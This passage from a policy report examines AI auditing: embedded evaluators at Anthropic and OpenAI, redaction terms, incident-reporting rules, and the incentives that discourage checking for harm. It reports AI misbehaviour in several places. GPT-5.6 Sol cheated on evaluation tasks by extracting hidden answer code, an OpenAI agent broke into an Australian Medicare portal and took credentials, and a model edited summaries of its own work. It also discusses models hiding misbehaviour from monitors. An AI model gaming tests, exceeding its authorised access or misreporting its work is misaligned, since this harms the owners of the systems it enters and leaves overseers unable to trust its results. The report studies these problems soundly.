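METR's evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what auditors can learn from greater access. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one, and let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. METR wanted to estimate how long a software task, measured in human working hours, the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures produced an estimate of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes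 produced more than 270. An auditor who received only the scores would have seen the higher figure and had no reason to doubt it. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

An auditor with white-box access can examine a model's internal activity for signs of goals that never show up in its answers. METR wanted to know whether future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from the developer's monitors. It concluded that traditional testing before release can't answer that question, which requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

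But these levels describe access to a model, and a deployed system contains much more. If the council's benefits assistant misstates the savings rule because the vendor gave it an out-of-date document, an auditor who inspects the model's weights will find nothing wrong with them. The auditor would need the vendor's documents and conversations to find the fault, and the council's records to find out whom it harmed.

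### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same day that his company would do so. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI referred days later to "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report.

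Reuters' sources said that in negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One source said the ideas discussed included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

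Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it cannot veto publication but can require cuts in "narrow" categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The team may not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team must also keep its work from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

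Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give it more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

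Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture for embedded evaluation in September, before settling most of the details. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length from statements by OpenAI and Apollo Research that contain most of the detailed terms. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will check the quality and coverage of the company's own alignment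 tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

| Agreement | Access to staff | Redaction rights | Publication | Funding | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Anthropic can require cuts in narrow, predefined categories | No approval needed; METR may criticise cuts | METR's own | Unclear |
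| Anthropic and SecureBio | Unclear | Covered by Anthropic's right of approval | Needs Anthropic's approval | Unclear | Review of one chapter |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Meant to be comparable to an employee's; details unsettled in September | Unsettled in September | Unsettled in September | Anthropic pays directly | Investment planned over five years |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Approved employees; others after OpenAI has been told | OpenAI may ask for cuts to confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports | Unclear | Four months |
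| OpenAI and METR | None listed in OpenAI's summary | OpenAI's standard practice is to cut confidential information | Unclear | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | One training run; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Researchers who can explain the tests | As for METR | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
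| OpenAI and Goodfire | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | As for METR | Will publish findings as the work progresses | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that regulators choose which examiners to send, while Anthropic chose METR itself and can choose someone else next time.

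### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but many safety researchers say OpenAI's programme does not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She compared their position to that of an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

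Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

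An employee who knows about a serious problem might therefore have to tell the company that she is talking to the assessors, which could discourage her even if OpenAI never refused a request. The deterrent would be stronger because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. All three view the new terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors still had to negotiate over small improvements in access when Altman had promised much more.

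Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it agreed to something narrower.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

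Both descriptions can be true. Saved versions of an unreleased model, training data and monitoring records are far more than an ordinary auditor of a software company would expect to see. But the critics are right that this is not employee-like access, because an employee doesn't need the company's permission to talk to a colleague in another team. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

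Apollo also thinks a fully independent evaluation needs employee-level access to all useful data, logs and documents, even those a developer would rather hide. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research. If a model does well on a test of whether it will let people switch it off, only someone who can see the training data can tell whether the developer trained it to pass. Under the pilot, OpenAI may withhold information to protect its intellectual property or for security or technical reasons, but not merely because the information looks bad.

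### Who pays the evaluator

More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on 18 September saying that independent evaluators should not be owned or governed by leading AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept any reward that depends on the findings.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. A fixed fee wouldn't break the letter's rule about rewards, but an evaluator that hopes for five years of work has a reason to avoid offending its client. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology.

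METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment for its risk assessments. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need AI companies' fees. The companies do give it free access to models and credits for running them, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

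Goodfire's position is less clear. Thezvi thinks its assignment looks much like contract work because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The prospect of a sale could influence an evaluator more than any fee, although Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour.

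Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for future access. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's main argument about an important risk, and five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access. This suggests that the dependence has not silenced METR, but less well-known evaluators may have more to lose. Anthropic says it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides establish a working relationship.

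### Two reports that METR could not publish freely

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a warning about its independence. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post.

In a footnote, METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

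Nothing suggests that OpenAI misused this right, but readers see only what the company approved. If an evaluator worked on five models and the company blocked the two worst reports, the other three might look like a complete and encouraging record. METR's warning helps, but a confidentiality agreement could have forbidden that too. Reuters saw one contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent.

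In the second case, the auditor had better terms, but more material was cut. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed much of the acceleration to AI.

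Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR says the public must rely on its judgement more than it would like. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration of AI development, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

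Readers can still see that Anthropic's benchmark results have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's finding that no significant bottleneck is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months is harder to judge. Thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so an outside expert who disagreed with the finding could not examine the reasoning behind it. METR had little confidence in the finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

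Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. "We redacted a lot", he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. His full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

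That argument is serious and would apply to any evaluator studying the same subject, but it is less convincing as a reason for the company alone to decide what the public may read. A third party bound to secrecy, such as a regulator's technical staff, could check whether the redacted passages support the published conclusions. McCandlish also stressed that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators. The embedded evaluators' October terms look narrower but may allow similar redactions, because Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as sensitive.

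### When access becomes evidence

Access alone is not evidence, according to an argument made at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. This is right, because what an auditor can learn from records also depends on how they were chosen. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the hiring agent makes no serious mistakes or that it mishandles one application in 200. She reads 1,000 applications and finds no mistakes. If she picked them at random, a faulty agent had only a 0.7% chance of producing such a clean sample, so she can now be about 99% sure that the agent is sound. But if the vendor picked the 1,000 applications and left out the mistakes, the sample would look clean either way, and she should still think both possibilities equally likely.

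Something similar can happen without intent to deceive, as when OpenAI first selected transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation and missed most of the activity.

Auditors with inside access can also find material that proves very little. At Anthropic, METR saw informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers. It also reasoned that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

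The clearest test is METR's (2026) *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and it gave METR non-public material to help assess that argument. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Inside access let METR judge the company's reasoning, but it did not supply the missing evidence. The review also did not show that the risk was high. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

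Access matters no less than method. In October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research published the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to METR, they found several new weaknesses. Nobody could have done that from a public chatbot account. Access yields evidence when the auditor can choose what to examine and check that the records are complete. It also matters to the public whether the auditor can publish how she reached her conclusions.

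### Audit laws and the White House accord

A law could set some of the terms that evaluators now negotiate with each company. Bills in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405 and SB 813) address AI audits.

AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. The agency would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. A council could look up an auditor before trusting its report, and an auditor who sold favourable findings would risk a public complaint. But registration would not give an honest auditor access to logs that the company withholds.

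SB 813, as introduced in the same year, would instead let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. This would give developers a strong reason to seek outside scrutiny, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier if they had a choice. A mistaken certificate might do more harm than a mistaken report, since it could weaken the case of someone the system had injured.

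The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A company that hired a weak auditor or ignored a strong one would face no legal penalty under the accord.

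OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Thezvi finds that plausible, but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access. If four short pilots with approved interviewees satisfy the accord, the accord requires considerably less than Altman promised.

### Audits that stop before the public

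Almost all of this work concerns what models might do in training or inside the company. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use". METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, and SecureBio is reviewing an argument about weapons. Accenture's work comes closest to everyday use, because Anthropic expects it to draw on the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI. But the announced tasks are tests of models and safeguards, and don't include following up the people those businesses serve.

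There are good reasons for these priorities. A model that hides its misbehaviour could do enormous damage, and few people outside the companies can study one. Keeping evaluators away from customer data also protects customers. The evaluators' skills also suit the task, since an expert in model internals may know nothing about hiring law or benefits rules.

A company can therefore have several teams of evaluators in its offices and still learn nothing from them about the residents a council's AI assistant has turned away. Laws such as New York City's require audits of some hiring tools, but the agreements of autumn 2026 do not enable anyone to look for that kind of harm.

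## Reporting of AI incidents

The public can learn that a council's AI benefits assistant wrongly turned away a resident only if someone reports it.

### How reports get lost

A harm must pass through five stages before it reaches a public record. Someone must notice it, link it to an AI system and report it to the right place. Whoever receives the report must believe it, then classify it correctly and share it. The table uses invented probabilities to follow the 100 eligible residents whom the assistant discourages in a year.

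| Stage | Share who get through | Residents left |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that she has missed out on money | 30% | 30 |
| Suspects the assistant | 40% | 12 |
| Finds out where to report it, and does | 25% | 3 |
| Convinces whoever reads the report | 50% | 1.5 |
| Has her report correctly classified and shared | 60% | 0.9 |

Each percentage applies only to the residents who got through the previous stage. A resident's chance of getting through every stage is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.009, or just under 1%. If the residents' chances are independent, there is about a 40% chance that a year of wrong answers leaves no public record.

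Most cases are lost early, because 88 of the 100 residents never suspect the assistant. If the council added a "report a problem" button and the other 12 all used it, the expected number of public records would rise only from 0.9 to 3.6. Automated detection doesn't depend on the resident noticing anything, but it finds only the failures that software can recognise.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds little work on how to help members of the public report incidents, for example when they lack technical knowledge. Companies also don't reliably pass on what they know. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring.

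### What counts as an incident

Someone who wants to report an event also needs to know whether it counts as an incident, and the main definitions differ. The table compares five of them. One comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and another from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents. The other three come from laws. Two of these, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

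| Source of the definition | What counts | Near misses | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human, labour or intellectual property rights | No | None | Nobody; the definition creates no duty to report |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Yes | None | The database's editors |
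| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | No | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | Only the deception | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
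| RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours | New York State |

An earlier version of the RAISE Act linked its definition of an incident to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition but sets a different deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

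The EU rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A company that doesn't check for harm may therefore never face a deadline.

Companies may also disagree about which harms are "serious". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies a central problem with the rule: that threshold is hard to apply uniformly. The Commission's draft guidance would narrow the duty in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An electricity company, for example, would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under the rules for its own sector.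 Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report separately to the AI Office, a duty the draft does not cover (European Commission, 2025).

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so providers may have little to report under it until the postponed rules for those systems take effect.

### A small harm to thousands of people

Suppose the vendor of the hotel chain's hiring agent rents it to 50 employers. In a year the agent rejects 5,000 applicants because they took time off to care for children, and each loses the chance of one interview.

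The OECD's definition probably covers this case because the definition includes a "series of events" and breaches of labour rights. The AI Incident Database could accept the case as an alleged harm. California's and New York's laws would not cover it, since nobody died and the agent caused no catastrophe.

Article 73 may cover these rejections. Its clause on fundamental rights doesn't require the harm to be serious, and the rejections could breach EU equality law because most people who take such breaks are women. But the vendor has to notice the pattern first, and each employer sees only about 100 of these rejections among thousands of others.

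A financial loss would be harder to fit under the definition. If a faulty benefits tool cost 5,000 households €300 each, the total would be €1.5 million, but no single household would have suffered serious harm to its property. The definition doesn't settle whether the provider should add the losses together. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats this as unresolved, along with whether a recurring fault counts as one incident or many.

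In the Commission's draft template for incident reports, the question about who was harmed focuses on the system's users. The users of an AI hiring agent are recruiters, so a vendor could fill in the form correctly and barely mention the job applicants.

### A serious near miss

If a hospital's high-risk AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and the patient dies as a result, the provider has ten days to report it under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. If a nurse notices the error before giving the drug, Article 73 does not require a report, even though the system has the same fault and a nurse at another hospital may miss it.

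Of the five definitions in the table, only the AI Incident Database's clearly includes this case, and somebody would have to submit it. SB 53 covers an event without injury only if a model deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The developer judges whether its own model meets these conditions, so it has some room to decide that nothing reportable happened.

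*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a proposal by Dixon and Frase, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to make companies report near misses and minor incidents as well. The objection is that this would create too much work. If there were 500 near misses for every serious injury, an authority that read every report by hand would spend nearly all its time on cases where nobody was hurt. A shorter form for near misses would reduce the work, and the authority could look for faults that several hospitals had reported. Other high-risk industries already collect reports of near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does so for AI.

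### Public databases

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds cases by searching reputable news media. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection, also accept submissions from anyone. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage them. It now contains more than 2,000 reports, which cover fewer incidents because several news stories can describe the same one.

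AI incident databases preserve cases that would otherwise be scattered across old newspapers, and developers can search them for mistakes others have made. They are much less useful for judging which harms are common. Suppose AI systems cause 20 fatal accidents and 5,000 unfair job rejections in a year. If journalists cover half of the accidents and one in 1,000 of the rejections, a database built from news reports will contain ten accidents and five rejections. A reader might conclude that fatal accidents were twice as common as unfair rejections, when the rejections were 250 times as common.

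Because the AI Incident Database depends on news reports, it undercounts near misses even more than other incidents. It accepts them, but journalists rarely hear about events such as a dose that a nurse corrected. The database offers several ways of classifying incidents, by cause or by type of harm, but its editors have not applied any of them to every entry, so the categories do not give a complete breakdown.

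The number of entries in the database also doesn't measure how often AI use causes harm, because it depends on how much people use AI and what share of the harm is recorded. If entries double in a year while use triples and the recorded share stays the same, harm per use has fallen by a third. Entries could also double with no change in use or in harm per use, if journalists' growing interest doubled the share of harm that was recorded.

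OpenAI's disclosures show how much the number of incidents a company reports can depend on how hard it searches for them. By October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents. A rival that spent nothing on searching could report far fewer incidents despite having a worse safety record.

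The number of incidents also depends on what is counted as one. In September, OpenAI published six reports of models acting against instructions, one of which covered 27 instances of a model editing summaries of its own work. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models".

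### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. It therefore falls outside this report's definition of a deployed system, but it entered the server of an outside agency that had no way to know about the test.

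OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it discovered a way to make the server run its commands. It retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials, and wrote files to the server. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, reports that OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed.

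The Australian parliament later published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the timeline. The article dates the break-in to 19 June because it was already the next day in Australia.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident while reviewing old test and training runs |
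| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform the national cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
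| 24 September | News of the incident becomes public |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises to a parliamentary inquiry |

The notice came 84 days after the break-in. For nearly eight weeks, OpenAI was apparently unaware of what its agent had done, and it found out only because the Hugging Face attack in July prompted it to review its records. Services Australia's own monitoring had missed the breach, so the agency depended entirely on OpenAI to report it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

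The second delay, after OpenAI documented the incident, is harder to excuse, because the weakness stayed open for at least another 34 days. OpenAI took 29 of those days to email Services Australia, which took another five to read the message, confirm the problem and shut the portal. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, accepted that the agency could handle the inbox better. Staff checked it once a day and it tended to attract hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff could easily disbelieve a genuine warning sent to such an inbox.

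OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. After those weeks of checking, the notice was still inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for Gallagher on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, the company listed credentials in a statement on what the model had retrieved. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

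### Which rules would have required a report

None of the five would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident.

- **The OECD and the AI Incident Database** impose no duties. The break-in fits the database's definition fairly well, as an alleged harm or near harm to property, but outsiders couldn't submit it before they knew about it.
- **Article 73** covers high-risk systems on the EU market. This was an unreleased model, the incident took place in Australia and the known harm was not serious.
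- **SB 53** would have required a death, an injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or deception of the developer that materially raised such a risk. The agent got round a government website's defences, and nothing OpenAI has published about the case describes it deceiving the company.
- **The RAISE Act** has the same definition and does not take effect until January 2027.

If the incident had qualified, and if OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August, the EU's and California's 15-day limits would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August if OpenAI had by then determined that an incident had occurred. No deadline would have started in June, because OpenAI did not yet know about the incident.

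Even then, the reports would have gone to authorities in Europe, California or New York. The reporting duties compared here don't require a developer to notify the organisation harmed by its system, and in this case only that organisation could close the security hole. A new law could require developers to notify the victim as well as a regulator. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

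A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. Services Australia notified Australia's privacy regulator of 165 data breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25. It sent 117 of those notices at least 50 days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI took 29 days without a clear legal duty, which was faster than most of the agency's notices, although the two kinds of case differ. A reporting deadline needs someone to check whether organisations meet it and a penalty for those that don't.

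### Confidential or public reports

The Medicare case is a good argument for keeping a report confidential at first. Until the evening of 15 September, anyone who learned how the agent had entered the portal might have done the same. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, which would have been sensible while his staff were still fixing the flaw.

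Confidentiality can also prompt reports that nobody would otherwise make. A nurse who corrected a dose may fear blame, and a hospital may fear a lawsuit. Aviation has long used confidential reports for this reason. A report may also contain patient details or trade secrets that the investigator needs but the public does not.

The first argument for public reporting is that it lets outsiders correct mistakes. They could spot the contradiction about credentials only because both the email and the later statement became public. The emails between officials, released after a senator requested them, also showed that the agency had rated the incident's impact "low" and that the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI's notice. A confidential system would have protected both the agency and the company from embarrassment.

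Public reports also warn people whom neither side thought to tell. For example, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and other organisations may have left keys exposed in the same way. Researchers also need published cases to find faults that recur across companies.

Under a voluntary framework OpenAI announced on 16 September, any employee can flag a case in which a model acted against its instructions or safety limits, and senior safety staff decide whether to publish it. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. It set no fixed time limit for complex cases, including those that may require it to notify another organisation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The incidents that matter most to outsiders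 can therefore take the longest to be published. The Medicare case was not among the six reports OpenAI published on the day of the announcement, although the company had known about it for at least five weeks.

Confidential and public reporting can be combined, because the reasons for secrecy weaken with time. A developer could tell the victim and a regulator within a few days, even if it didn't yet have all the facts, and publish an account once the victim had fixed the weakness. The regulator would need the power to set a deadline for publication, since a company or an embarrassed agency could otherwise keep investigating indefinitely. The public account could leave out names and technical details that would help an attacker. For the council's assistant, the account would need to give only the savings rule the assistant got wrong, the dates and an estimate of how many people saw the answer.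 Other councils that use the same assistant could then ask it the same question.

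## Why those who could look or speak often do not

Many of the people best placed to find out what an AI system does have reasons not to look, or to keep quiet about what they know. A company that never checks for harm has nothing to report. Checking costs money, and a bad result can cost far more if it leads to lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers.

### When looking pays

Economists would treat the decision as a comparison of costs and benefits. An organisation that considers only its own finances will look for a fault if

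*qB* > *C* + *qL*,

where *q* is the chance that the fault exists, *B* is what the organisation gains by finding and fixing it, *C* is the cost of looking, and *L* is the cost of the lawsuits and lost reputation that follow if it finds the fault.

Suppose the vendor of the hotel chain's hiring agent is considering a study of whether the agent rejects people who took time off to care for children. The study would cost €40,000, and there is a one-in-four chance the fault exists. Fixing it would earn the vendor €400,000 from employers who want better shortlists, but lawsuits and bad publicity would cost €800,000. The expected benefit is €100,000 and the expected cost, including the study, is €240,000, so the vendor is €140,000 better off if it doesn't run the study.

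Cheaper monitoring wouldn't change the decision, since the vendor would expect to lose €100,000 even if the study were free. The expected loss grows as a fault becomes more likely, and would reach €240,000 if the chance were one in two. Finding the fault might be worth millions to the applicants, but they don't pay the vendor, so their benefit adds nothing to *B*.

The table shows how three kinds of rule could change the decision:

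- **Duty to look:** the vendor must run the study or risk a €1 million fine.
- **Penalty for ignorance:** the vendor pays €4 million if an outsider finds a fault it never checked for.
- **Credit for disclosure:** a vendor that finds, fixes and discloses the fault pays €200,000 instead of €800,000.

| Rule | Expected result of looking | Expected result of not looking | Does the vendor look? |
|---|---|---|---|
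| None | −€140,000 | €0 | No |
| Duty to look, 10% chance of a fine | −€140,000 | −€100,000 | No |
| Duty to look, 20% chance of a fine | −€140,000 | −€200,000 | Yes |
| Penalty for ignorance, 5% chance that an outsider finds an existing fault | −€140,000 | −€50,000 | No |
| Penalty for ignorance, 20% chance that an outsider finds an existing fault | −€140,000 | −€200,000 | Yes |
| Credit for disclosure | €10,000 | €0 | Yes |

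Except under the penalty for ignorance, the table assumes that no outsider would find the fault.

A large penalty for ignorance achieves little if account bans and trade secrecy keep outsiders from finding anything. A duty to look needs an authority to enforce it, and even then the vendor might comply by reading only 20 CVs. Credit for disclosure doesn't depend on outside discovery or frequent fines, but applicants might receive less compensation, though they would probably receive none if the vendor never looked.

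Real organisations are less calculating than this. A vendor's lawyers may fear a result that its engineers want to see, and many managers never consider the question. But research on other kinds of regulation describes similar behaviour. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reviews work on "deliberate ignorance", in which firms avoid research that might expose them to legal risk. It also cites economists who argue that firms report on themselves only when reporting costs less than withholding the information.

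### What developers publish

The developer of a popular chatbot already has much of the data it would need to monitor the system, but may keep quiet about what it finds because a single fault could expose it to claims from thousands of users. If it publishes a failure rate and its rivals don't, customers may also conclude that its product is the worst.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much such companies disclose. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering how each built its main model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every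 indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then respond.

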